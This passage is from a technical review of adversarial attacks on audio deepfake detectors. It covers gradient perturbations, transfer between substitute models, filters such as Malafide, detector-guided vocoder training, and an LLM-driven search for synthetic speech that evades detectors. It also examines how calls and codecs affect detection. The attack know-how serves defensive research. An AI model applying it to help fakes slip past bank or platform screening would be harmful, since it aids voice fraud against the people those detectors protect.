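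The two PGD budgets are ten times the inaudible budgets in the study by Kawa and colleagues. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, the L∞ budget allows a perturbation only 20 decibels below the speech, which a listener might well hear. The Res-TSSDNet result is therefore strong evidence that an undilated one-dimensional network can fail, but not that it fails under changes too small to hear.

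The success rates are also a poor way to rank the detectors, since Kayhan and Yan adjusted the number of PGD steps for each one to get similar rates. The step counts are more informative. With the L∞ budget, attacks on Res-TSSDNet and AASIST needed 20 steps, while more than a quarter of those on RawGAT-ST still failed after 100. AASIST and RawGAT-ST differ this much despite being closely related, so a TCN's similarity to Res-TSSDNet is reason to suspect that it is vulnerable, but not enough to predict how large a perturbation it would withstand.

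Ismail Fawaz and colleagues provide broader evidence of how attacks affect one-dimensional convolutions outside speech. They attacked their residual network for time series with FGSM and the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start. On average across the 85 datasets, the iterative attack cut accuracy by 57% and FGSM cut it by 43%. On Ham, a food-authenticity dataset, accuracy fell from 80% to 21%. Both attacks lowered accuracy on every dataset but one, where overfitting had already reduced it to 30%.

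The budget in those tests was ε = 0.1. Series in this collection usually have a standard deviation of 1, so the perturbation was about 20 decibels below the signal, similar to Kayhan and Yan's L∞ budget. The network averages its outputs over time before classifying, as many TCNs do, but it has no dilation. Many of the series are also far shorter than an audio clip. If longer series are easier to attack, as the results on these datasets weakly suggest, audio should be at least as vulnerable as these series.

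### Attacks that train a generator

The closest thing to an attack on dilated filters in a small waveform detector alters recordings with a second neural network instead of calculating a gradient for each one. In *SHIELD*, Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained generators to rewrite fake speech so that detectors would accept it as real. During training, each generator received feedback from a group of detectors and from another network that tried to tell its output from real speech. A penalty discouraged large changes to the waveform, but no fixed limit applied to their size.

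Three generators had very different effects on detection accuracy:

| Detector and test data | Before the attack | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-TSSDNet, ASVspoof 2019 | 98.2% | 75.0% | 70.7% | 3.2% |
| Inc-TSSDNet, In-the-Wild | 99.1% | 56.8% | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| Res-TSSDNet, ASVspoof 2019 | 93.4% | 63.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| RawNet3, ASVspoof 2019 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.2% | 94.5% |

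The third generator almost completely defeated Inc-TSSDNet on ASVspoof 2019 but left it with 80.7% accuracy on In-the-Wild, a dataset of real and fake speech from interviews and other online recordings. RawNet3 failed against the first generator and held up against the other two, which is almost the opposite of Res-TSSDNet's pattern. A detector's accuracy against one generator is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy against another.

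It is also uncertain how much access these attacks had, because the paper does not name the pretrained detectors that the generators learned from, and these may or may not have included the detectors under attack. The quality check compared spectrograms and did not involve listening. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can defeat a detector that uses parallel dilated filters, but not that the change was small.

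In *Audio-deepfake detection*, Rabhi, Bakiras and Di Pietro (2024) used generators to attack Deep4SNet, which classifies each recording from an image of the histogram of its sample values. They had the full model, including its weights, but call the attack "graybox" because the attacker knows nothing about any added defence. A generator that started from random noise produced histograms that the detector accepted as real 99.9% of the time, which they report as a fall in the detector's accuracy from 98.5% to 0.08%. A second generator, which started from the histogram of a spliced-together voice command, succeeded 96.3% of the time.

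This attack generated new histograms rather than adding a small perturbation to speech. Some of the histograms could not have come from any recording, and Rabhi and colleagues did not turn them back into audio. Even without an attack, Deep4SNet classified 91.1% of 1,000 four-second clips of ordinary noise as real speech. A histogram discards the order of the samples, so speech has the same histogram whether it is played forwards or backwards. A TCN keeps that order, which makes Deep4SNet a particularly poor guide to how a TCN would behave.

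### A wider comparison with doubtful figures

Uddin and colleagues attacked six waveform detectors and six spectrogram detectors with FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool on five datasets. Their comparison could in principle show whether waveform detectors are easier to attack. The results identify the waveform detectors by the codes R1 to R6, and most of these are probably among RawNet2, RawNet3, RawBoost and the two TSSDNets, which the paper cites. The spectrogram detectors are ABCCapsNet, EfficientNet, FFD, CORE, F3Net and CQTNet, several of which come from image analysis.

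On ASVspoof 2019, the raw-audio detectors had an average EER of 10% before the attacks. FGSM raised it to 40%, PGD to 80%, C&W to 20% and DeepFool to 16%. C&W and DeepFool may have pushed many fakes past the threshold despite the smaller increases. Both attacks stop near the boundary unless the attacker sets a margin, so those fakes could still score lower than most real speech, which would keep the EER low. Success rates at a fixed threshold would show whether this happened, but the tables contain only the EER and a related measure of how well the scores separate the classes.

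Uddin and colleagues describe R1 and R5 as the more robust raw-audio detectors. Averaged over the five datasets, R5 had the lowest EER under FGSM, at 40%, but its EER was 91% under PGD. RawNet3 also resisted one attack and failed badly against another in the tests by Kawa and colleagues.

The budgets make these results weaker evidence about small perturbations. The FGSM budgets ranged up to 0.2. The PGD budgets ranged from 0.003 to 0.06, so even the lowest was three times the highest L∞ budget that Kawa and colleagues chose. The tables do not show which budgets produced the EERs.

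The spectrogram half of the comparison has more serious problems:

- The results for CQTNet match the average of the whole group almost exactly, to within 0.01, on every dataset and under all four attacks.
- On ASVspoof 5, each of the other five spectrogram detectors has exactly the same results under FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool, although these attacks work very differently.
- Some pairs of figures are mathematically impossible. Under FGSM on ASVspoof 2019, ABCCapsNet has an EER of 24% and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.52. The AUC is the chance that a random bona fide recording outscores a random spoof. With an EER of 24%, 76% of bona fide recordings score above the threshold and 76% of spoofs score below it, so the AUC must be at least 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58.

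These faults look like errors in compiling the tables, and they make any comparison between the two groups unreliable. The raw-audio averages for FGSM and PGD are more credible because they agree with the individual entries, but they come from large perturbations tested on networks that are not fully identified.

### Worst cases and real fraud

A successful white-box attack proves that a damaging perturbation exists within the attack's budget, but a failed attack does not rule one out, because a better method may still find it. AutoAttack reduces the risk of missing such a perturbation by combining several attacks that need no manual tuning.

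*MixedTruth* (2026) tests PGD and AutoAttack on TruMix, a recent detector of synthetic speech and synthetic background sound, and shows that it is still vulnerable. PGD with 20 steps succeeded in 75% of attempts at ε = 0.0005 and in 97% at ε = 0.004. Listeners in the study by Kawa and colleagues could not hear perturbations at the smaller ε.

*Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024) tested AASIST, its light version, RawNet2 and RawGAT-ST on 100 fakes from each of three datasets, and used software and human ratings to judge the sound. White-box attacks fooled the detectors without making the speech sound much different from the original fake. Fakes from synthesisers absent from the detectors' training data were more likely to evade detection. This fits the high error rates on unfamiliar data, since a fake that already scores close to the threshold needs only a small perturbation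 to cross it.

All these attacks require the detector's weights. An attacker can download the weights of an open detector, and Kayhan and Yan attacked publicly available versions of all three of their targets. If a bank keeps its detector's weights private, the attacker has to rely on a substitute model or on the bank's responses. The tests also give the perturbed file straight to the detector, whereas a phone call would alter it on the way.

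The success rates apply only to fakes that have been perturbed. None of these studies collected recordings from real fraud cases, so their results can't be used to estimate how often criminals perturb their fakes. Suppose one fraudulent call in 1,000 carries a perturbation that succeeds 95% of the time, and the detector misses 5% of ordinary fakes. Out of 1,000 fraudulent calls, about 50 would get through without any perturbation and about one because of it. The share of perturbed calls could rise quickly, since someone who has written the attack program can run it on every later fake.

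## Attacks with little or no access to the detector

An attacker without the detector's weights can still compute a perturbation on a substitute model or search for one by querying the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), an account of a contest on image classifiers, suggests attacking several substitutes at once, because a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model. Querying the target usually takes much longer per recording but doesn't require training a substitute.

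### Why a perturbation can fool a second model

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used the linear approximation described earlier to calculate how much a borrowed perturbation raises the target's error. With an L2 budget of ε, the increase is

ε · ‖∇J‖₂ · cos θ,

where ∇J is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient.

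The cosine between the attacker's gradient and the target's is 1 when the attacker has full access to the target. For two unrelated gradients over 64,000 samples, it is typically about 1/√64,000, or 0.004. If the two models are similar enough that the cosine is 0.1, a perturbation computed on one has a tenth of the effect of a white-box perturbation on the other, but 25 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

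Training data is one likely source of this alignment, since networks trained on the same recordings can share fragile features. Demontis and colleagues also argue that a good substitute's error changes little when it is retrained on a new sample of data. In their tests on handwritten digits, simpler substitutes worked better on average, though they warn that complexity should be compared only between models of the same type.

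The formula also explains why an attack that stops as soon as it fools the substitute often fails on other models. If both models need the same shift and have gradients of the same size, and the cosine is 0.25, a perturbation just large enough to fool the substitute gives the target only a quarter of the shift it needs. Consistent with this, *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of attacks on a system that screens for cloned voices, reports that most of the recordings that transferred were ones the substitute had misclassified with high confidence.

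### Transfer between three spoofing detectors

Kawa and colleagues also tested each of their three detectors on perturbations computed from the other two. The averages below cover all three attacks at all three settings, except in the last column, which covers only the settings where their volunteers could not hear the perturbation.

| Substitute | Target | Clean EER | Average EER under attack | Highest EER, inaudible settings |
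|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRNet | LCNN | 2.3% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| LCNN | SpecRNet | 2.6% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| RawNet3 | LCNN | 2.3% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| RawNet3 | SpecRNet | 2.6% | 10.5% | 10.4% |
| LCNN | RawNet3 | 1.8% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| SpecRNet | RawNet3 | 1.8% | 6.1% | 7.5% |

Keeping the detector secret clearly helps, since inaudible perturbations made with full access had raised the EERs of LCNN and SpecRNet to 95% and 98%. But an EER of 25% or 35% would still make a detector nearly useless for screening calls. Transfer to and from RawNet3 is weak but not negligible, since perturbations made against LCNN multiplied RawNet3's error rate by about five.

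An attack's strength against the substitute poorly predicted its strength against the target. FAB raised RawNet3's EER to as much as 85%, but the perturbations it computed on RawNet3 left LCNN and SpecRNet at their clean error rates at every setting. FGSM raised RawNet3's EER to only 21%, but at its strongest setting, its RawNet3 perturbations raised SpecRNet's EER to almost the same level. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the substitute's decision boundary, which leaves little margin for a target with a different boundary.

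### Model size and other explanations

Kawa and colleagues first suspected that attacks transfer between LCNN and SpecRNet because both use LFCC features. They repeated the attacks with MFCC features, got comparable results, and concluded that the cause was network size. They suggest that networks of different sizes learn different patterns. LCNN has about 467,000 parameters and SpecRNet 278,000, compared with 15.5 million for RawNet3.

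The experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from that of input type, because RawNet3 is both the only large model and the only one that takes raw audio. The MFCC check does not solve this problem, because swapping LFCC and MFCC barely changes the front end. Both summarise the logarithm of the energy in a set of frequency bands, and they differ mainly in how they space the bands. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, found that perturbations transfer between the two almost without loss.

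Deng and colleagues trained image-style ResNets on LFCC, MFCC and spectrogram features, and a RawNet on waveforms. With default extraction settings, perturbations computed on one kind of spectral feature fooled detectors using another at least 96% of the time. They fooled the waveform detector 0% of the time. Perturbations computed on the waveform detector fooled the LFCC detector 64% of the time, the MFCC detector 39% and the spectrogram detector 99%. The spectral perturbations may have failed on the waveform detector because a gradient computed through spectral features points only in directions that change band energies, while a waveform network may depend on other properties, such as phase.

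This favours the front end as an explanation, but the waveform detector also had a different architecture from the rest. Deng and colleagues trained three waveform detectors of the same design on the same data, with inputs of 40,000, 48,000 and 64,600 samples. Perturbations computed on one fooled another at most 1% of the time, whether the recording had to be cut or extended to fit, so similar size was clearly not enough for an attack to transfer. Deng and colleagues did not attack a second copy with the same input length, so retraining alone may have been enough to break the attack.

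Larger studies of images also suggest that factors other than model size explain how well attacks transfer. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured transfer between 69 image classifiers of similar accuracy. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most, and the design of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic components. In a grouping based on how easily attacks passed between classifiers, the small and base versions of the same transformer were in the same group.

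Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the causes of transfer more carefully. They trained 60 detectors of fake faces, combining six networks, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. With AutoAttack, sharing a network between the source and target detectors raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, and sharing training data raised it by 3. With a version of C&W whose adversarial examples also had to survive small rotations and noise, sharing a network raised it by 13 points and sharing training data by 19. The main cause of transfer therefore depends on the attack, and there may be no single explanation for all three of Kawa and colleagues' attacks.

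A direct test on speech would need two more detectors, a small one that takes raw audio and a large one that takes LFCC features. Res-TSSDNet, the waveform network by Hua and colleagues, has 350,000 parameters and could serve as the small one. If size is the cause, perturbations from LCNN should transfer to Res-TSSDNet and fail on the large LFCC network. If the front end is the cause, the reverse should happen.

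### Changing the spectrogram or the waveform

The attacker can also choose between perturbing the waveform directly and perturbing the spectrogram's magnitudes, then converting the result back to audio. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026) compares the two approaches, using AASIST as the substitute throughout. All the perturbations were universal, meaning that the same one was applied to every recording.

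The study used fakes from four vocoders, which turn spectrograms into waveforms as the last stage of many speech synthesisers. The three targets were a ResNet with LFCC features, an LCNN with constant-Q cepstral coefficients (CQCC), and a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a sequence in both directions. Before the attacks, speech-recognition software got 4.0% of words wrong (the word error rate).

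| Attack | SNR | Word error rate | Success on AASIST | ResNet, LFCC | LCNN, CQCC | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, PGD | 11 dB | 5.2% | 39.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waveform, PGD | 33 dB | 4.0% | 34.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 35.5% |
| Waveform, C&W | 24 dB | 4.1% | 83.6% | 100% | 100% | 77.4% |
| Waveform, basic iterative | 7 dB | 12.8% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Waveform, FGSM | 3 dB | 17.5% | 0% | 75.3% | 100% | 74.8% |

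The waveform attacks transferred more widely than the spectrogram attacks. The spectrogram version of PGD completely defeated the LFCC detector but hardly affected the other two targets, even though it was much louder than the waveform version. Three other spectrogram attacks, at 42 to 50 dB SNR, had average success rates below 10% against every target.

Two of the waveform attacks damaged the speech. FGSM's perturbation was almost as strong as the voice and quadrupled the word error rate, so its high success rates are weak evidence about subtle perturbations. PGD and C&W left the words intact and are better evidence. PGD and the basic iterative method had the same step size and stated budget and differed only in their starting point, yet the gap between them was 27 decibels, which suggests that their actual budgets differed.

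"Success" also has two meanings in this table. For AASIST, it means a fake passed as real. The other three detectors identify which vocoder produced a recording, and any wrong vocoder counts as a success, so a perturbation could score 100% without making any fake pass as genuine. The study also doesn't compare the perturbations with random noise at the same level. FGSM failed entirely on AASIST but still disrupted all three targets, which suggests that ordinary noise might cause much of the same disruption. The results are therefore good evidence that the front end affects how well a perturbation transfers between detectors, but weak evidence about how often a fake would get past a secret detector.

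### One filter for each spoofing method

*Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) uses a filter instead of added noise. The attack uses a known detector's gradients to adjust the filter until fakes from one synthesis or conversion method score as bona fide, then applies the filter to new fakes from the same method. The filter has far fewer values to adjust than a recording has samples, works on clips of any length, and can run during a live call. ASVspoof 5 later included filters of this kind in its test data.

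Such a filter has a simple effect on a convolutional network that takes raw audio. If m is the attacker's filter, w is a filter in the detector's first layer and x is the recording, then

w ∗ (m ∗ x) = (w ∗ m) ∗ x,

where ∗ stands for convolution. Filtering the recording is equivalent, apart from edge effects, to replacing every first-layer filter w with w ∗ m. The attacker in effect rewrites the first layer without touching the weights. This also holds for a standard TCN that runs directly on the waveform, whatever its dilation.

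The next table gives the highest EER on ASVspoof 2019 across all the filter lengths tested. The third detector uses a self-supervised speech encoder.

| Filter computed on | AASIST | RawNet2 | Self-supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 13.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| RawNet2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-supervised detector | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

Transfer was uneven even between related detectors. AASIST's encoder comes from RawNet2, and filters computed on AASIST worked as well on RawNet2 as RawNet2's own did. Filters computed on RawNet2 had little effect on AASIST, and those from the self-supervised detector made AASIST more accurate. RawNet2 did badly under every filter, so it may be sensitive to filtering in general. A test with random filters would have shown how much of the increase in its errors was due to the attack.

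Longer filters added audible reverberation and could distort a cloned voice so much that it no longer passed speaker verification. In a system that combined verification with AASIST, a filter of intermediate length raised the overall EER from 1.2% to 11.2%. When the self-supervised detector replaced AASIST, the same kind of attack had almost no effect, even when the attacker had full access.

### A speech generator trained to evade detection

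Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, built the evasion into the vocoder. They kept the detector's weights fixed and continued training an existing vocoder on its usual objective, plus a penalty whenever the detector recognised the output as fake. After training, the vocoder needs no access to the detector and generates speech as fast as before. A perturbation budget does not apply because there is no clean recording to compare the output with.

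One version of the attack was trained against RawNet2 alone. It raised RawNet2's EER from 5.8% to 39.1%. It also raised the EERs of two detectors not used in training, TSSD from 3.4% to 38.3% and AASIST from 0.9% to 21.1%. TSSD is either Res-TSSDNet or Inc-TSSDNet, both close relatives of a TCN. A version trained against both RawNet2 and TSSD raised the EERs to 43.9% for RawNet2, 43.3% for TSSD and 23.3% for AASIST. Against this version, RawNet2 caught only 7% of the fakes at its usual threshold.

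In a test with 20 expert listeners, the retrained vocoders sounded more realistic than the original. Cui and colleagues suggest that listeners can hear some of the flaws that detectors respond to, so removing those flaws helps the audio evade detection and sound more realistic.

The detectors had learned to recognise fakes made with the original vocoder. Any further training of the vocoder might have changed its traces enough to cause detection errors, as an unfamiliar generator does. Cui and colleagues did not train a comparison vocoder for the same time without the detector penalty. The increase in TSSD's EER is therefore good evidence that the new speech evades an unseen detector, but not that RawNet2's feedback was the cause.

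### Finding fakes that already pass

*FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the text and choose settings such as voice and speed for an ordinary speech synthesiser, without altering the synthesiser or the audio it produces. After each attempt, the language model receives the detector's score, and a warning if the new clip is too similar to earlier ones, and uses this feedback to choose the next input. The method needs a score for every attempt but no weights or gradients.

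They tested eight transformer detectors on 500 clips from each of three synthesisers. For comparison, the same language model wrote inputs without feedback. One detector had been trained on ASVspoof 5, which includes speech from VITS, one of the three synthesisers. It missed 17% of VITS clips without feedback and 81% with feedback when the search began from a few earlier examples. Another detector's miss rate on XTTS clips rose from 2% to 96%, but a third detector missed about 4% of XTTS clips with or without the search. On Kokoro, the remaining synthesiser, several detectors missed nearly every clip before any search began.

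Clips found with one detector tended to fool the others more often than clips made without feedback. An attacker could therefore search with a public detector and use the resulting clips against a private one.

Because these clips are ordinary synthetic speech, a network could resist every small perturbation and still miss them. Some evidence suggests that more varied training data helps. Fine-tuning AASIST on clips found with another detector cut its miss rate on ordinary VITS speech from 15.2% to 0.2%, while fine-tuning on clips made without feedback cut it to 5.2%. (The table labels these figures as accuracy, but they make sense only as error rates.) Dehdashtian and colleagues did not report a new search against the fine-tuned detectors, which would have been a harder test.

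### A TCN whose weights are secret

No published study appears to have tested whether perturbations transfer to a standard TCN spoofing detector. For a TCN that uses LFCC or mel features, the closest evidence is the transfer between LCNN and SpecRNet. An attacker with similar training data could build a substitute that uses the same kind of features, and inaudible perturbations crafted on it might raise the TCN's EER to 25% or more. This would depend on whether the two networks' gradients stay aligned when one network filters along time and the other treats the spectrogram as an image, which is untested. The studies of image models suggest that this difference would weaken transfer, but they don't show how much.

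The evidence is more mixed for TCNs that take raw audio. Deng and colleagues found almost no transfer between waveform detectors with different input lengths, while Cui and colleagues' vocoder severely affected TSSD without using its gradients. The two attacks differ in that a perturbation fitted to one recording can depend on details of one network, whereas a vocoder has to change its speech in a way that works for every sentence.

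A low success rate from one substitute is also weak evidence of safety if the attacker can try again. In the study by Mamede and colleagues, a single substitute fooled the target with an average of 7% of images under AutoAttack and 20% under C&W. But for 64% of images, at least one perturbation from the whole collection worked, even after they excluded substitutes that shared the target's network or its full training data. The attacker would need some response from the target to find out which perturbation worked. A bank can limit failed logins, but someone posting a fake clip may be able to upload many versions until one gets through.

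The missing experiment on whether attacks transfer to a TCN would be easy to run because Kawa and colleagues have published their code. A researcher could train a standard TCN on the same data and LFCC features, then test it on perturbations generated using LCNN and SpecRNet. Training and testing a two-dimensional network of the same size in the same way would show whether the TCN's design made any difference.

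## What calls, codecs and public challenges show

The ASVspoof 5 challenge was in effect a large test of how well adversarial attacks transfer between detectors. Its organisers prepared the adversarial recordings before any team submitted a detector, so nobody could tailor an attack to a particular entry. None of the leading entries was identified as a TCN, nor were any of the detectors in recent studies of calls and watermarks. RawNet2 is the detector most similar to a TCN in this evidence.

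### Adversarial filters in ASVspoof 5

The evaluation set had sixteen kinds of spoofed speech, and seven of them were ordinary fakes with an adversarial filter added. Three used Malafide, which hides a fake from spoofing detectors. Three used Malacopula, which targets speaker verification by making a cloned voice match the customer's more closely, and one used both filters. Malacopula raises the waveform to successive powers, filters each one separately and adds the results. The training and development sets contained no filtered speech, so the teams could not learn the filters' traces from them.

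These filters noticeably degrade the audio. In *Malacopula* (2024), quality ratings clustered around 3 and 4 for the unfiltered fakes and between 1 and 2 for the filtered versions. Long Malafide filters are also audible. The challenge is therefore good evidence about changes designed to fool a detector, but weak evidence about changes too small to hear.

Teams could enter a closed condition, which allowed only the official training data, or an open one, which also allowed speech encoders pretrained on other recordings. The best EER was 8.6% in the closed condition and 2.6% in the open one. The organisers' AASIST and RawNet2 baselines had EERs of 29.1% and 36.0%.

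Wang and colleagues evaluated 53 teams and compared attacks by the challenge's weighted error measure, on which a detector that accepts everything scores 1. Adding Malafide to one synthesiser's speech made it much harder for the better half of the closed entries to detect. Malacopula had less effect, and the winning entry did better on two attacks that included it than on the unfiltered versions, perhaps because the filter leaves its own traces.

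Some ordinary fakes were harder to detect than the filtered ones. Of eight attacks that Wang and colleagues examined closely in the closed condition, the hardest to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins pieces of recorded speech. In the open condition, the hardest was YourTTS, a public voice-cloning system, with a detection cost of 0.33. Filtered speech was still generally harder to detect than other fakes in the open condition, but by a much smaller margin.

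Individual systems show a similar pattern. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports EERs of about 5% on the four attacks that include Malacopula, higher than on the other attacks. The newer system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an EER of 3.6% overall, 5.0% on one Malacopula attack and 7.7% on YourTTS.

*Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) describes a small detector that did far worse, an AASIST entry trained partly on recordings with added noise, echo and compression. Its overall EER was 25.3%, slightly better than the baseline's. Its detection cost was 0.865 on one Malafide attack and at least 0.994 on the attack with both filters, where it was almost useless.

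### The winning designs and their thresholds

In each condition, the top five entries all combined two to ten networks. In the closed condition, the winner used transformers on the raw waveform, and the runner-up used ten image-style ResNets on mel-spectrograms. The fourth-placed team combined RawNet2 and AASIST networks, which it trained on extra recordings altered by vocoders and codecs. Its EER was 14.3%, less than half that of either baseline.

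In the open condition, the top teams used the pretrained encoders wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, mostly followed by small classifiers. The best single-network entry had an EER of 5.6%.

Several of the best entries would have failed in use because their scores did not suit the threshold, which the organisers had fixed in advance at −ln(1.9), or about −0.64. That threshold assumes that scores are log-likelihood ratios. The open winner's scores ran from 0 to 1, so every recording passed. Its detection cost was 1.0 at that threshold, compared with 0.075 at the best possible one. Converting each score y to ln(y/(1 − y)) largely fixed the problem. Without this conversion, the system would accept every fake, whether or not it had been adversarially perturbed.

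### Speech sent through real platforms

A call changes speech in more ways than a codec alone. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected about 600 hours of real and fake speech, including versions sent through seven calling and messaging platforms. They used a virtual audio device to play each recording into the platform on one computer and recorded what arrived at another. They then checked the words with speech-recognition software and discarded recordings whose content had changed.

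The table gives the EER of a detector after different kinds of training. The detector uses the pretrained XLS-R encoder, and AASIST classifies the encoder's output. The RTCFake training data included calls over Zoom and QQ but not Telegram.

| Training data | Original files | Zoom | QQ | Telegram | All seven platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 51.2% | 54.7% | 29.7% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
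| RTCFake, original files | 5.4% | 6.8% | 20.4% | 19.1% | 13.8% |
| RTCFake, transmitted files | 9.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| Both | 6.1% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Both, with matching | 4.8% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

A detector trained on the original files made two and a half times as many errors on transmitted speech, but the increase varied by platform. Zoom had little effect, while QQ nearly quadrupled the error rate. But QQ made the detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 more accurate.

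To find out which cues a call removes, Xue and colleagues compared the features of each recording before and after transmission. Features of individual short slices changed much more than features of whole speech sounds, such as vowels. Xue and colleagues suggest that platforms preserve what listeners need to understand the words but lose fine acoustic detail. Averaging over a whole speech sound also smooths out random changes, which may explain part of the difference.

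The matching in the last row of the table builds on this finding. During training, it averages the features within each speech sound and penalises any difference between the original and transmitted versions. The detector still worked better when classifying slices than whole speech sounds, with an overall EER of 5.8% against 7.5%, so some of the evidence in the fine detail must survive a call. In a TCN, the early layers pick up this detail and would be the most exposed.

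### Processing inside a call

Software on the caller's device usually cleans up the microphone signal before it reaches the codec. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection*, simulated this processing on ASVspoof 2019 with WebRTC, a widely used open-source toolkit for calls. They added an echo and removed it, added background noise and suppressed it, evened out the volume, and then cut stretches that the software classified as silence. Each row below also includes the steps in the rows above it.

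| Step | AASIST | XLS-R with AASIST | XLS-R with AASIST, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Echo added | 10.2% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Echo cancellation | 5.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Noise added | 17.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Noise suppression | 15.2% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Volume control | 43.6% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Silence removal | 47.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% |

Noise suppression slightly reduced errors for six of the seven existing detectors tested. AASIST lost most of its accuracy at volume control, while the version with XLS-R lost the most at silence removal. When Xue and colleagues applied the steps separately, each did much less damage, so the losses came largely from the combination. For example, volume control can amplify distortions that echo cancellation introduces.

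Echo cancellation sometimes deleted real speech along with the echo, and noise suppression broke up some of the harmonics, the regularly spaced frequencies that make up a voiced sound. Volume control flattened the natural rise and fall in loudness, and silence removal then changed the rhythm of the remaining speech. A TCN with a long receptive field could therefore lose the timing cues that are hardest for an attacker to disturb.

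The simulation may exaggerate this loss, because real call systems often fill a silent gap with artificial background noise instead of closing it. The simulation also leaves out codecs and lost packets. The last column shows that training can recover much of the accuracy. The detector in that column learned from clean and processed versions of the same speech, with a penalty for differences between their features. Training on both versions without the penalty gave a final EER of 17.4%.

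### An inaudible change that nobody aimed at a detector

A watermark hides a message in audio, for instance to record who made it. Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, added watermarks with WavMark, a neural network that hides 16 bits in each second of sound. They had no access to the detectors' gradients and did not adjust the watermark to fool the detectors. The SNR was 38.6 decibels, so for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 the change averages about 0.0006 per sample. That is close to the smallest L∞ budget in the tests by Kawa and colleagues, whose volunteers could not hear the perturbations made with that budget.

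The table gives the EERs of three of the seven detectors before and after watermarking.

| Test set | XLS-R with SLS classifier | AASIST | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021, phone-style speech | 2.9% to 29.3% | 11.5% to 30.8% | 9.5% to 30.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 1.9% to 33.9% | 21.1% to 35.1% | 22.4% to 36.4% |
| Fake or Real | 5.1% to 6.4% | 21.6% to 23.0% | 48.5% to 47.5% |
| In-the-Wild | 7.5% to 8.1% | 43.0% to 43.9% | 49.0% to 49.8% |

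If the figures for ASVspoof 2021 are right, the most damaging adversarial change of the watermark's size must do at least as much harm as the watermark, which is only one of many possible changes that large. An attacker with the detector's gradients can search for the most damaging one. Unlike random noise, a watermark may alter every recording in a similar way, so its effects on the score can add up.

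Yong and colleagues watermarked both real and fake speech, and in AASIST and RawNet2 the watermark changed the features of real speech more than those of fake speech. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from detectors rejecting real speakers, which would not help a fraudster.

The size of the effect is also open to doubt. On the phone-style recordings, the seven detectors' EERs rose from between 2% and 11% to between 29.3% and 30.8%. It would be surprising if networks of such different designs were almost equally sensitive. A fault common to all the tests, such as damaged files, could produce the same pattern.

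Yong and colleagues suggest that clean studio speech leaves detectors dependent on fragile cues, but ASVspoof 2021 also includes transmission and compression effects. The researchers did not test random noise at the same level as the watermark, which would have shown whether the watermark's structure mattered. Their result justifies repeating the experiment, but it is not yet strong evidence of how sensitive detectors are.

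### What a channel does to an attack

A channel can weaken a perturbation, but it can also weaken the detector. Suppose a detector scores a fake m points below its threshold, and a perturbation raises the score by s points. The fake passes if s is greater than m. If a channel preserves a fraction r of the perturbation's effect and a fraction q of the detector's margin, the fake passes when

r·s > q·m.

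With a margin of m = 2 and a shift of s = 3, the attack works on the original file. If the channel halves the shift to 1.5 but leaves the margin at 2, the detector catches the fake. If the channel also halves the margin to 1, a shift of 1.5 is enough for the fake to pass.

Narrow-band phone codecs can weaken both an adversarial perturbation and the detector it targets. They discard everything above 4,000 hertz, including any part of the perturbation in that range and any traces of the speech generator that the detector could have used. A perturbation spread evenly up to 8,000 hertz would keep half its power.

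Compression can also make real speech look fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports a detector that was nearly perfect on every ASVspoof 5 attack but did badly on the real recordings, and attributes the poor performance to codecs. The paper describes only the real recordings as compressed, but Wang and colleagues compressed some real and some fake recordings, so compression alone may not explain the difference. Training on Encodec, a neural codec, had little effect. Adding noise, room echoes and other distortions to the training data brought the EER below 5.6%, the best result for a single network in the challenge.

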